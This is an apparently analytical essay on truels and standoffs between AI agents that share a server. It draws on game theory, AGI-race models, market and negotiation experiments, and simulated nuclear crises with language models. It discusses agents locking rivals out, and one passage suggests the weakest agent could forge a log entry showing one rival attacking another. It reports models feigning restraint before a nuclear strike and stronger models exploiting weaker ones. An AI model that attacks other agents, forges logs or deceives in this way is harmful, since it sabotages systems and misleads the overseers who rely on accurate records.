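The first move is worth more to A than to B whenever C passes throughout. A and B are then fighting a duel whose winner must face C, with C shooting first. By the duel formula, A wins its fight with B with probability a/(a + b − ab) if it starts and (a − ab)/(a + b − ab) if it does not. The difference is

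ab/(a + b − ab).

Swapping a and b leaves this expression unchanged, so acting first in that fight helps B as much as A. But A is more likely than B to survive the duel with C that follows, so the same gain is worth more to A. In the example, acting first adds 2/3 to either agent's chance of winning the fight. A then beats C 2/3 of the time, and B does so 4/7 of the time. Multiplying the gain by these chances gives the 44 and 38 points.

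The results are similar when A, B and C have accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. By Ferguson's formulas, if A acts before B, A wins 47% of the time, B 6% and C 46%, which makes A the favourite by only one percentage point. If B acts before A, A wins 19% of the time, B 31% and C 50%.

In a duel between players with accuracies of 0.1 and 0.067, going first raises either player's chance of winning by only about four percentage points, compared with 67 points when the accuracies are 1 and 2/3.

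### When two players would both swap turns

Xu considers whether B and C might both be willing to reverse their turns in the order C, B, A. With accuracies of 1, 2/3 and 1/3, they have no reason to, because the swap changes nothing. With accuracies of 1, 0.4 and 0.3, both of them gain:

| Order | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, B, A | 42.0% | 19.3% | 38.7% |
| B, C, A | 29.4% | 31.7% | 38.9% |

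If C opens, its best move is to pass and leave the shot at A to B. After the swap, C knows whether B has hit before it acts. If A is out, C has the first shot in the duel with B, as before. If B has missed, C can shoot at A before A removes B. That shot lowers A's chance of winning and raises those of both B and C. C gains only slightly, because a hit leaves B with the next turn, while B gains a great deal because it would otherwise be certain to lose.

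When A never misses, C cannot lose by letting B go first, because it can still pass on its later turn. B's interest depends on what C would do:

- If C would pass in either position, the swap makes no difference.
- If C would pass as the opening player but shoot at A after a miss by B, both gain.
- If C would shoot at A in either position, C gains and B loses the same amount.

B and C both gain from swapping turns in only a narrow range of cases. If C's accuracy is 0.3, B's must be between about 0.32 and 0.41. Agents that choose their own timing would not need an agreement to swap, since C could wait until B had made its attempt.

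### Racing to strike first

The truel's rules fix the order of turns or leave it to chance. On a shared server, the order depends partly on how quickly each agent decides what to do and sends the command. Speed is therefore a separate capability from accuracy, and A and B have much more reason than C to improve it.

If players can act whenever they like, each must decide how long to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models this decision for two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all human cognitive work. The players are states or companies, such as the United States and China, not software agents. The first to deploy is called the leader and the other the follower.

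Let G be the economic value of AGI and π the probability that it is safe when the leader deploys it. Safety research takes time, so π rises the longer the leader waits. If the system turns out to be unsafe, both players suffer a loss L. The leader also pays an investment cost I, and the follower receives a share S of the value if all goes well. The leader's expected payoff is

(1 − S) × π × G − (1 − π) × L − I,

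and the follower's is

S × π × G − (1 − π) × L.

A player wants to deploy first once leading is better than following. The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both expressions, so it cancels, and the threshold for G is

I/((1 − 2S) × π).

The size of the catastrophe therefore does not affect when the players strike. Suppose that I is 1, L is 10, π is one half and the follower gets nothing. The threshold for striking is then a G of 2, but the leader does not break even until G reaches 12. If G is 6, the leader expects to lose 3 and the follower expects to lose 5, so each would rather lead. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Raising L to 100 leaves the lower threshold at 2 but moves the upper one to 102, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

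Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. In a nuclear standoff, a player that holds fire keeps the status quo, which the model values at zero. Let π now be the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate. Striking pays only if G exceeds

(I + (1 − π) × L)/π,

which is 12 with the same numbers. This threshold rises with L, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

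The contrast depends heavily on what the rival does while a player waits. In the nuclear case the rival waits too, but in the AGI case it deploys at once, with the same risk. If the AGI rival held back for as long as the player did, waiting would be worth zero there too, and the threshold would again be 12. Tan defends the assumption of immediate deployment by treating the race as already under way and the rival's acceleration as given. A 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, instead lets the players choose whether to race. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first.

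Tan accepts that information about the rival can change the decision. If reliable monitoring shows that the rival is far from being able to deploy, a player can safely wait. Once the rival is close, the same monitoring can set off a rush.

For the size of the catastrophe, L, to cancel out, the risk must also be the same whoever deploys. Tan examines a player that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If it puts its own chance of a safe outcome at 0.50 and the rival's at 0.45, its threshold falls from 2 to 1, and a larger L lowers it further. By the same formula, a player that puts the rival's chance at 0.55 has a threshold of 3, and a larger L makes it more willing to wait. A player could easily rate the rival as safer if the rival were going to spend longer on safety research.

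### If the second mover keeps something, or a third can answer

Tan assumes that S is close to zero because whoever gets AGI first would dominate every field, including military power. In the truel, S is also close to zero for B when A shoots first and never misses, but not for C, which still wins a third of the time despite acting after A.

Giving the follower a modest share does less than one might expect. With the numbers above, a share of one quarter raises the threshold for deploying from 2 to 4. It also raises the leader's break-even point from 12 to 16, because the leader now keeps less of the value. The range in which players deploy at an expected loss therefore becomes slightly wider. It closes only when the share reaches

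(1 − π) × L/(I + 2(1 − π) × L),

which is 45% in the example and approaches one half as L grows. At an equal split, nobody gains by leading. Tan suggests a "windfall clause", an agreement to share the profits from AGI, as a way of moving towards this point.

Tan also argues that the result holds for more than two players, because a catastrophe would hurt all of them and so still cancels. That is true of a third player that can only share in the loss. A third player that can strike back at the leader is different, because the cost of retaliation falls on the leader alone. If the follower gets nothing and retaliation has an expected cost of K to the leader, the threshold becomes

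(I + K)/π.

With K at 5, it is 12, as in the nuclear case. Tan gets a similar effect from a legal penalty that the leader would have to put up money for before deploying. Retaliation would have the same effect without a regulator, as long as the third player survived the first move and could identify who made it.

The risk of retaliation does not always deter a first strike. If A opens the truel by removing B, it faces a shot from C that hits one time in three, whereas passing exposes it to a shot from B that hits two times in three, so A strikes. If the accuracies of A, B and C are instead 1, 0.9 and 0.8, C's return shot is much more dangerous, and A can do better by waiting if it expects B to wait too.

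### Do faster AI agents do better?

The clearest measurements of a speed advantage among AI agents come from simulated markets. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built one at Microsoft in which some agents shopped for customers and others sold for restaurants or building contractors. Each shopping agent was told to find everything its customer needed at the lowest price, and could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay.

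The shopping agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times, but it was smaller when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. In that case, the mildest, it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%, a ratio of about 4.5.

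A business's position in the search results mattered much less. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, regardless of their order. The advantage therefore came from making an offer early, apparently because the agents stopped comparing once they had an acceptable one. A seller could gain more by answering faster than by improving its product.

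These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more patient. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between hotels and presented each choice in two orders. Five models, all small and open-weight, took the first-listed option at least 88% of the time, while the more capable ones mostly weighed price and quality. That is encouraging, but the models saw all the options at once, so the result doesn't show whether they would wait for a second offer. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) still found that AI shoppers had a strong bias towards whatever came first.

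Acting early can also be an advantage when later agents copy or defer to earlier ones. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) measured the correlation between options' market shares among the first 30 agents and their shares among all later agents. Even under weak social influence, the correlation was at least 0.76 in every population of language models, compared with 0.32 among human participants. *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026) found that the first speaker in debates between agents won more often than chance, regardless of the model or the side it argued.

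Markets differ from fights, however, because a seller that answers first wins one sale without disabling its competitors. They can still bid for the next sale, and they can't disable the winner in return. The market results show that speed can decide whom a third party chooses, but they don't show whether attacking first is an advantage.

The game in *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) comes somewhat closer to a standoff. Four agents were placed in a simulated world that did not pause while they thought, and each had to commit to one of four rooms. Three held food, which was worth most to an agent that had the room to itself. The fourth was a death room, where an agent lost a point. Only one agent knew which room that was.

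Eight leading models took part, and their speeds differed widely. GPT-5.6 Terra typically needed 2.4 seconds for a turn and took 13 turns in a game, while Grok 4.6 needed 8.7 seconds and took four. But speed was only weakly related to the results. Among agents that did not know which room was fatal, the fastest model entered it in 33% of games, the second fastest in 25%, and the slowest in 39%. Informed agents got a food room to themselves between 86% and 100% of the time, with no pattern by speed.

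The voting rules probably made speed less valuable. Casey and colleagues accepted votes for 45 seconds after the announced deadline so that slow models could still vote. Votes were also public and final, so an agent that waited could see how others had voted. Most importantly, no agent could stop another from acting, whereas on a shared server, an agent that locks another out early can take away its next turn.

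## How the value of survival changes the incentive to attack

In the standard truel, a standoff that never ends is worth nothing to anyone, so somebody eventually has to shoot. This assumption fits agents that can't finish their jobs if a rival finishes its own, such as the three on the shared server. Many other agents could finish their work even if their rivals kept their access, and attacking would risk something they already have.

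An agent in a standoff may have one of three aims. It may want to be the sole survivor, as in the standard truel, to survive, preferably with few rivals, or only to survive, regardless of who else does. A single number, s, can represent all three aims. Let sole survival be worth 1, death 0, and a standoff that lasts forever s to each player. An agent that wants to be the sole survivor has an s of 0, one that only wants to survive has an s of 1, and one that prefers few rivals has an s somewhere in between.

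### What peace must be worth

Suppose C, B and A again have accuracies of 1/3, 2/3 and 1 and act in that order. Everyone is holding fire, but once anyone shoots, the fighting continues until one player is left. Each player then compares s with its chance of winning if it fires the first shot. The best target for C and B is A, and the best target for A is B.

C therefore keeps the peace when s is at least 0.312, B when it is at least 0.381 and A when it is at least 0.667. Peace requires all three, so it holds only when s is at least 0.667. A, the strongest player, has the most reason to break the peace, even though it does worst if B shoots first.

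Suppose s is 0.5. C and B would both rather have peace than shoot first. But A will shoot B if it gets a turn, so B shoots at A instead of holding fire. C foresees this and passes. The result is the ordinary fight, which A wins 22% of the time, B 38% and C 40%. All three would have preferred peace, and A loses the most without it. The same happens for any s between 0.397 and 0.667. A would gain if it could bind itself not to shoot, but it cannot do so under the rules.

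If A never misses, it can remove B and then has to survive only one shot from C. Its threshold is therefore 1 − c, so peace is easier to keep when C is a better shot. With accuracies of 1, 0.9 and 0.8, the thresholds are 0.20 for A, 0.17 for B and 0.23 for C. If peace gave each player a third of the winner's prize, that would be enough to stop anyone from shooting. In the first example, the thresholds add up to 1.36, so no division of the prize could satisfy all three players, and peace would have to be worth more in total than victory.

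These figures depend on the assumption that a single shot starts a fight to the end. Suppose instead that only a hit starts a fight, and the players go back to holding fire after a miss. B's threshold rises to 0.571, because a miss no longer gets it killed. C's falls to 0.143, because a miss no longer sets A and B against each other. A never misses, so its threshold stays the same.

C therefore gains from breaking the peace mostly because its rivals then fight each other, and hardly at all because it might hit one of them. If a single shot is enough to start that fight, C would do best to fire without hitting anyone. It would then win 40% of the time in the first example and 81% of the time with accuracies of 1, 0.9 and 0.8. So even if three skilled agents have little reason to attack one another openly, the weakest has a lot to gain from a false alarm. On a shared server, it might raise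 one by forging a log entry that shows one rival attacking the other.

### If players only want to survive

When s is 1, no agent gains by shooting first. Even A would give up certain survival for a two-thirds chance of it. Peace is an equilibrium, but fighting can be one too.

*On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel* (Kehagias, 2023) analyses the two-player case. Both players act at the same time, and each receives one unit for every turn it stays alive. Killing the opponent brings no reward, and later turns count for less than earlier ones. If behaviour can depend only on who is alive, there are exactly two equilibria, one in which neither player ever shoots and one in which both shoot on every turn. A player under fire can protect itself only by killing the attacker, so two players who want only to survive can still be stuck in a fight.

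Both players do better under peace, whatever their accuracies. Suppose their accuracies are 2/3 and 1/3, and each turn counts for 1% less than the one before. By Kehagias's formula, constant shooting gives the stronger player 58% of its payoff from peace and the weaker player 15% of its own. Kehagias adds that peace can still be better for both if killing is rewarded, as long as they care enough about the future. The reward for a kill comes only once, but players are rewarded for surviving on every turn.

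Peace is fragile if the players simply never shoot, because a player loses nothing by shooting at an opponent who will never shoot back. It is firmer if each player holds fire only until the other shoots, and then shoots on every later turn. An attacker then risks being shot, but a more accurate attacker risks less, because the opponent must survive to retaliate. A nearly perfect shot therefore risks little in a duel. In a truel, a third player is left to shoot back. Mastrakoulis and Kehagias leave equilibria of this kind, in which players respond to past shots, as an open problem for their game with any number of players.

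A truce with an expiry date fails because, if both players plan to hold fire until a certain turn and shoot from then on, each gains by starting one turn early, while the other is still holding fire. Moving the date forward does not help, because the same reasoning applies to the new date. But patient players can be in equilibrium when they shoot for a set number of turns and then stop for good, since anyone who started again would bring back the fighting.

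In the early 1970s, the computer scientist Donald Knuth argued in "The Triel: A New Solution" that it is optimal for everyone to pass if, and only if, there are three players. Part of his reasoning was that an opponent concerned only with their own survival has no reason to shoot back at a player who passes.

Chow (1996), in the newsgroup thread *Archive discussion*, found the argument unsatisfactory and reported that Knuth had agreed in correspondence that the paper was seriously flawed. Chow objects more broadly that people who discuss the truel tend to assume each player has a single optimal strategy. With more than two players, there may be no optimal strategy, or several. Anyone who calls a strategy optimal must therefore define the word and prove that the strategy fits the definition.

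If "optimal" means that the strategies form an equilibrium, whether universal passing is optimal depends on what the players want. Chow proposes a game with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in which only sole survival counts. Universal passing is not an equilibrium there, because it gives everyone nothing and any player could do better by shooting. If players want only to survive, universal passing is an equilibrium in the three-player example above. It is also an equilibrium in Kehagias's duel, so under this definition the result is not specific to three-player games.

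### Perfect shots and ranked preferences

Bossert and colleagues study the remaining aim, to survive with few rivals. Their players are perfect shots who want first to survive, then to have few surviving opponents, and lastly not to be left with the opponent they dislike more, their "antagonist". Even a player that dies would rather both opponents died too. A ranking is enough, without a number such as s, because the players have no probabilities to weigh.

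In the one-round game with a fixed order, one or two players survive. With more rounds, all the shooting takes place in the first two rounds, and exactly one player survives. If one player is nobody's antagonist, that player survives. Otherwise the antagonisms form a circle, and the result can depend on the number of rounds. Suppose player 1's antagonist is player 2, player 2's is player 3, and player 3's is player 1. Then player 1 survives if the number of rounds is odd, and player 3 survives if it is even.

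In a single round where everyone fires at once, it can be an equilibrium for the players to shoot in a circle and all die. If one player is nobody's antagonist, there is a second equilibrium in which that player fires into the air and the other two shoot each other.

With more rounds, nobody survives in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Any two players left after an early round would shoot each other in the next, so surviving with a single rival is no use. The player who is nobody's antagonist can no longer benefit from sitting out, because either of the others, if it is going to die anyway, would rather hold fire and leave its two opponents alive to kill each other in the following round.

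Universal restraint is not an equilibrium in any of these games. Bossert and colleagues then consider what would happen if players could make binding agreements. They call an outcome stable, or "in the core", if no player or group has a plan that would make all its members better off. They use two versions of this test. In the first, a group must have a single plan that works whatever outsiders do. In the second, it can choose its plan after learning the outsiders' plans, which makes it easier for a group to upset an outcome.

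| Version of the game | Survivors in equilibrium | Survivors with binding agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, one round | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Fixed order, several rounds | 1 | 1, or no stable outcome |
| All at once, one round | 0 or 1 | 3, sometimes also 1 |
| All at once, several rounds | 0 | 3, sometimes also 1 |

When everyone fires at once, the survival of all three is always stable. If two players agree to attack the third, the third can still shoot one of them in the same round, and that one would have been better off not attacking. The survival of one player is also stable if that player is nobody's antagonist, but only under the first version of the test.

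Binding agreements do not protect all three players when players take turns in a fixed order. Players 1 and 2 can agree that player 1 will shoot player 3, who has not yet had a turn, and that the shooting will then stop. This leaves each of them with one rival instead of two, and player 3 cannot respond. In the longer game, player 1 can make a plan with one opponent that removes both opponents. Player 1's sole survival is therefore the only outcome that can be stable, and it is not stable if both opponents regard player 1 as their antagonist.

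So whether an enforceable truce would hold on a server depends partly on how quickly a lockout takes effect. Two agents can safely combine against the third if the lockout takes effect before the target can act, but if commands already under way still go through, the target may lock out one of its attackers too.

### Known last rounds and enforcement

Players have less reason to hold fire when they know which round is last, because nobody can punish a shot fired in it. If the other two are holding fire, a player can shoot one of them and end up with one rival instead of two. The players all know this, so they expect shooting in the last round. Holding fire in the round before therefore cannot secure a lasting peace, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

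The calculation changes if nobody knows which round will be the last. Let δ be the probability that another round follows. Let r be the value of surviving with one rival and s the value of surviving with two. All three players fire at once, never miss and are currently holding fire. If one of them shoots a rival and the game then stops, it gets r. If there is another round, the two survivors shoot each other and it gets nothing. Breaking the peace is therefore worth (1 − δ) × r, and peace holds when

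s ≥ (1 − δ) × r.

If r is 0.8 and s is 0.5, peace requires only a 37.5% chance of another round (δ). When the players know a round is the last, δ is zero, and peace fails if any player would rather have one rival than two.

In a related argument about games with a known number of rounds, Bossert and colleagues argue that a player who defects alone in the first round dies in the next. They therefore consider it plausible that all three players would survive if they could communicate, even without a way to enforce their agreement. This explains why players might hold fire early on, but they would still be tempted to wait and defect in the last round.

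An enforced penalty can remove that temptation. In the first example, with s at 0.5, A gains 0.167 by breaking the peace, so an expected penalty of that size would be enough to stop it. Only A needs to face the penalty, since B and C already prefer peace to shooting first. A would also benefit from the penalty, because without it the agents would fight, and A wins that fight only 22% of the time. This doesn't show whether unequal agents can arrange such a truce in practice.

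### Rivals that nobody has seen

In all of these games, the players know who else is taking part, but an agent on a real system might overlook a dormant account, a monitoring program or an agent that joined an hour ago.

*First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) examines how this affects the case for striking first. It starts from the "Dark Forest" argument, named after a novel by Liu Cixin, that a civilization should immediately attack any other it detects. Dam generalizes this to any agent that has located another and must strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. Ten of the sixteen earlier treatments Dam reviewed assume a known set of players.

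In Dam's model, the "roster" is open, meaning no agent can know that its list of the others is complete. The agent wants to survive for as many steps as possible, and no attack is certain to work. An unseen agent may attack it, attack the rival it has located, or help it, and may base that choice on what the agent does.

Suppose the located rival will certainly attack on every later step. Its attacks succeed 99% of the time, the agent's strikes succeed 90% of the time, and the agent has a 90% chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks it. Over the current step and the next two, the agent can expect to be present for 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. Striking is better by 0.72 steps, as long as no unseen agent acts.

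An unseen agent could reverse this. It might remove the rival itself, attack the agent only if it has struck, and help it only if it has not. In the worst case, striking then gives almost 0.9 steps fewer than doing nothing. If w is the probability that an unseen agent acts, the case for striking is safe only while

(1 − w) × 0.72 ≥ w × 0.9,

which means that w can be at most 0.445. In general, let m be the advantage of a course of action when no unseen agent acts, a the chance of getting through a quiet step and n the number of later steps. The limit on w is

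m/(m + a(n − 1)).

Dam proves that m is always smaller than a(n − 1), so the limit is always below one half. The limit also falls as the agent looks further ahead, because an unseen agent then has more time to affect the outcome. For the same aggressive rival, the limit is 0.398 over six later steps and 0.039 over two hundred.

When there is an even chance that an unseen agent acts, facts about the known rival are no longer enough to justify striking first, because some belief about the unseen agents would favour a different course. An agent can still have a sound case for attacking if it has good evidence that the unseen agents will not intervene. Facts about the rival are also not enough to justify collaborating or doing nothing, and Dam states that the results are not a recommendation for any course.

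The limit does not apply to an agent that knows every other course would destroy it. If the agent knows its rival completely and can rule out help from unseen agents, the limit for collaborating can approach one, but the limit for striking stays below one half, at 0.471 in the two-step example. Slow replies make a first strike easier to justify. With six later steps, the limit rises from 0.398 to 0.525 if no unseen agent can respond before the third step, and to 0.768 if none can respond before the fifth. Agents on the same server cannot count on such delays.

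Dam also shows that a strike can protect the attacker by exposing it to a weak enemy, which makes it a less attractive target for a strong one. Suppose a strong unseen agent, whose attack works 99% of the time, can attack only once and wants to do the most damage. A strike reveals the attacker to a second unseen agent, which succeeds only 10% of the time but attacks before the strong agent does. The strong agent is then slightly less likely to find the attacker still there, so it attacks somewhere else. In Dam's example, the attacker survives for an expected 4.87 of seven steps if it strikes and 1.97 if it does nothing. The strike doesn't deter the strong agent, because the attacker poses no threat to it.

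### Restraint in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) bears on whether language models hold fire when they could attack. In each of its 21 games, models played the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of themselves. Every game had two sides, so they were duels rather than truels.

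One side had more nuclear warheads (1,944 to 347), and the other had more army divisions (140 to 16). Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each also announced an intention, which did not have to match its action. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side reached the level of threatening a strategic strike, which would target cities. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level that a simulated accident raised to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving ground. The mildest action any model took was returning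 all forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7% of choices.

Part of this aggression probably comes from the rules. A side that held back while the other escalated lost territory, so restraint could last only if both sides practised it. In a game with no deadline, two copies of GPT-5.2 held back for all 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. Two copies of Claude played a different scenario, also without a deadline, and used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn. That game ended on the seventh. Kehagias's duel has the same two outcomes, lasting peace and constant fighting, but two games are too few to show that the models were following its logic.

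Stronger weapons did not help a side that was unwilling to use them. Payne notes that GPT-5.2 had nuclear superiority in the games without a deadline but lost every one it played against another model. Its opponents learned that they could escalate safely.

Using nuclear weapons did little to make opponents back down, either. After a tactical strike, the opponent de-escalated 18% of the time in the study's main text and 14% in its appendix. *Shall we play a game?*, Payne's (2026) summary of the study, gives 25%, which is the study's figure for all nuclear actions, including threats. By all three figures, opponents usually held their ground or escalated further.

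Deadlines made a large difference to who won:

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

These figures exclude games between copies of the same model. With those games included, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

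In one game with a limit of 20 turns, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint. On turn 19 it ordered a series of tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini, relying on its opponent's past behaviour, had just predicted that GPT-5.2 would use only conventional forces. Reasoning backwards from the deadline would have suggested an attack shortly before the end. GPT-5.2's explanation fits that reasoning, since it wrote that it was losing and that turn 19 had to prepare for turn 20.

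The deadlines may not be the whole explanation, because the games with and without them used different scenarios. In one deadline scenario, the models were told that the side that hesitated faced annihilation. In another, defeat meant the end of the government, and in a third, whoever held more territory at the deadline took everything. These stakes made restraint less valuable, even apart from the deadline. Payne acknowledges the problem but argues that each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to suggest that time pressure was responsible. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would be a better test. The study also included few games, and newer models have replaced all three that were tested.

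The study's crises had only two sides, so it cannot show how a third power would have affected the models' restraint. Whatever one side lost the other gained, and neither could benefit by waiting while others fought. An attacker that beat its opponent also had no third power to fear. Payne leaves crises with more than two parties to future work.

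## Bargaining, truces and alliances between unequal agents

The simulated leaders in Payne's nuclear crises could announce their intentions, but they could not form alliances because each crisis had only two sides. Among three agents, any two can agree to act against the third. The two weaker ones can combine against the strongest, and the strongest can offer one of them better terms. Talk doesn't change anyone's accuracy or the order of turns, so it matters only if it changes what an agent does, and an agent can always break a promise.

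### A promise that would help both weaker agents

If C, B and A again shoot in that order, with accuracies of 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and cannot communicate, C passes because hitting A would give B the first shot in the duel that follows. B would much prefer C to shoot at A.

B could therefore make an offer. If C shoots at A and hits, B will skip its next turn, so that C has the first shot in their duel. C would then win that duel with probability 3/7 instead of 1/7, and its overall chance would be

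1/3 × 3/7 + 2/3 × 25/63 = 77/189, or 0.407.

That is slightly better than the 0.397 it gets by passing.

| What happens | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| C passes | 22.2% | 38.1% | 39.7% |
| C shoots at A, and B keeps its promise | 14.8% | 44.4% | 40.7% |
| C shoots at A, and B breaks its promise | 14.8% | 54.0% | 31.2% |

Both weaker agents gain from the deal if B keeps its word. But after A is eliminated, B wins 6/7 of the time by shooting immediately and only 4/7 by waiting. C can work this out in advance, so it ignores the offer and passes. To be believed, B would have to lose at least 2/7 of the value of winning if it broke the promise. For example, it might hand over a deposit or need its reputation for later dealings.

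In the random order, B and C need no such deal, because each already does best by aiming at A.

### Why no alliance is safe from a better offer

A can bargain too. If C shoots at B instead of passing, A's chance of winning rises from 22% to 48%, while C's falls from 40% to 26%. A gains more than C loses, so if the winner can share its prize, A can promise C enough to make the shot worthwhile. On the shared server, A might offer to run C's program after finishing its own.

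Suppose the agents can enforce promises of this kind. Together, A and B can secure an average of 95% of the prize, whatever C does. B and C can secure 85%, and A and C 75%. These figures add up to 255%, but in any division of the prize the three pairs' shares add up to only 200%, because each agent belongs to two pairs. At least one pair can therefore always do better by making its own deal.

Enforcement alone doesn't settle who allies with whom. If B and C agree to share the prize equally, A can offer one of them more than half, and the agent left out can reply with another offer. Bossert and colleagues found stable agreements in some of their games, but their players had no prize to share and so could not bid for allies this way.

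### When a pact outlasts its enemy

Suppose B and C have brought A down and could now leave each other alone. Let r again be the value of surviving with one rival, where sole survival is worth 1. If the first shot starts a fight to the end, the duel formula shows when each partner prefers peace. B keeps the pact if

r ≥ b/(b + c − bc),

and C keeps it if

r ≥ c/(b + c − bc).

| Accuracies of B and C | Peace must be worth this much to B | And this much to C |
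|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 2/3, 1/3 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.1, 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| 0.1, 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The stronger partner is more likely to break the pact. Peace is easiest to keep when the partners are equally skilled and most of their attacks would fail.

The two thresholds always add up to more than 1, so promising to split the winner's prize can never satisfy both partners. To satisfy both, peace must be worth more in total than victory, which is impossible if only one of their programs can run.

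Peace is harder to keep once A is gone. If A, B and C have accuracies of 1, 0.9 and 0.8, peace among all three has to be worth only 0.23 to each. Without A, B has only C to fear, and peace has to be worth 0.92 to B. C may do better to leave A in place as a check on B, especially if nothing else would restrain B afterwards.

A penalty can make up the difference, as it can among three agents. A new enemy that neither partner could beat alone can also hold them together. That enemy might be A, if it can find a way back into the system.

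### Do stronger models get better deals?

Language models can make offers and threats in plain language, and several experiments have tested how well they do it. The largest, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models and up to ten agents at a time. In each game, the agents divided a set of items, negotiated a treaty, or decided which public projects to fund.

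Zhang and colleagues varied the number of agents, the agents' capability and how much their interests conflicted. They measured capability by each model's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They also varied how many tokens, or pieces of text, a model could use for reasoning.

More capable models increased the joint gain (how much of the available value the agents got together) and also extracted more from weaker agents. In an invented example, two weak agents reach a deal worth 10 points and take 5 each. A stronger agent then replaces one of them and finds a deal worth 14, but keeps 10 for itself. The joint gain rises by 4 points, while the remaining weak agent gets 4 points instead of 5.

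Zhang and colleagues found that the shift from fair to exploitative play occurs within the capability range of the leading models of the time. Choosing a more capable agent therefore doesn't guarantee that everyone benefits.

Calling a division exploitative requires a standard of fairness. A Princeton undergraduate thesis, also called *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), used two. It used the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the agents' gains over having no deal, for the items and the treaty. If two agents divide 12 points and would get nothing without a deal, each should get 6. If one of them would get 4 points without a deal, that agent should get 8 and the other 4. The thesis used Lindahl cost sharing, in which agents who benefit more from a project contribute more to it, for the public projects.

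In Zhang and colleagues' results, gaps in capability disrupted the treaty talks less than the other two games. In the thesis, however, the signs of exploitation were strongest in the treaty game and the division of items. In the budgeting game, the main problem was that agents failed to coordinate when money was short. Both findings about treaties may hold, since a stronger agent could take an unfair share of a treaty even if that share grows little as the gap widens. These results give little reason to think that a treaty protects the weaker party.

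Evidence on groups of more than two agents is the most relevant to standoffs, but it is limited. In the thesis's preliminary experiments, more capable agents could keep their advantage in larger groups, and sometimes increase it, by forming coalitions and using focal points, which are obvious proposals that a group can settle on. In a truel, by contrast, adding a third player often hurts the strongest one. The results probably differ because a good negotiator is useful as an ally, while a good shot is mainly a threat to the other players.

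### Why more reasoning may not help

Giving the models more tokens for reasoning did not reliably improve their results in Zhang and colleagues' games. Hakimov (2025) did find that reasoning improved negotiation in three dialogue games and three languages. But each model played against a copy of itself, and reasoning helped the models collaborate and cope with complex tasks. Neither benefit necessarily gets an agent a larger share against a different model.

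*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) suggests another possible reason. In its experiments, agents often worked out early and accurately what the other side wanted, but did not reliably use this knowledge to trade one concession for another. Opening offers and small accommodations shaped the talks more than any plan did. An agent with this weakness might know that B wants A gone and still not ask B for anything in return for its help.

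A model's general capability is only a rough guide to how well it will do in a negotiation. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied bargaining in supply chains, where each side had private information. Capability determined how much value the agents created, but how they divided it depended heavily on which company had developed each model, and this could outweigh a difference in capability. The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of cases, but they took more than twice as many rounds as the theoretical benchmark, and the delay lost them 21% to 34% of the value that an ideal deal would have created. In a standoff, slow talks would also leave more time for an agent to attack.

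Operators can narrow the gap between models. *PieArena* (2026) gave negotiating agents a harness (extra software around the model), which improved weaker models a great deal and the leading ones only modestly.

### Price pacts between vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents on long tasks, runs a contest called Vending-Bench Arena, in which rival models can make agreements, break them and keep dealing with one another. The contest builds on *Vending-Bench 2*, a test that gives a model $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make as much money as possible. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints. In the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They may trade and cooperate, but each is scored on its own final bank balance.

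In the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, competed in six of these games. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, the models knew that their rivals were AIs but not which model was using which human pseudonym. They could complain to simulated management, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that every complaint got the same automatic reply and management never stepped in.

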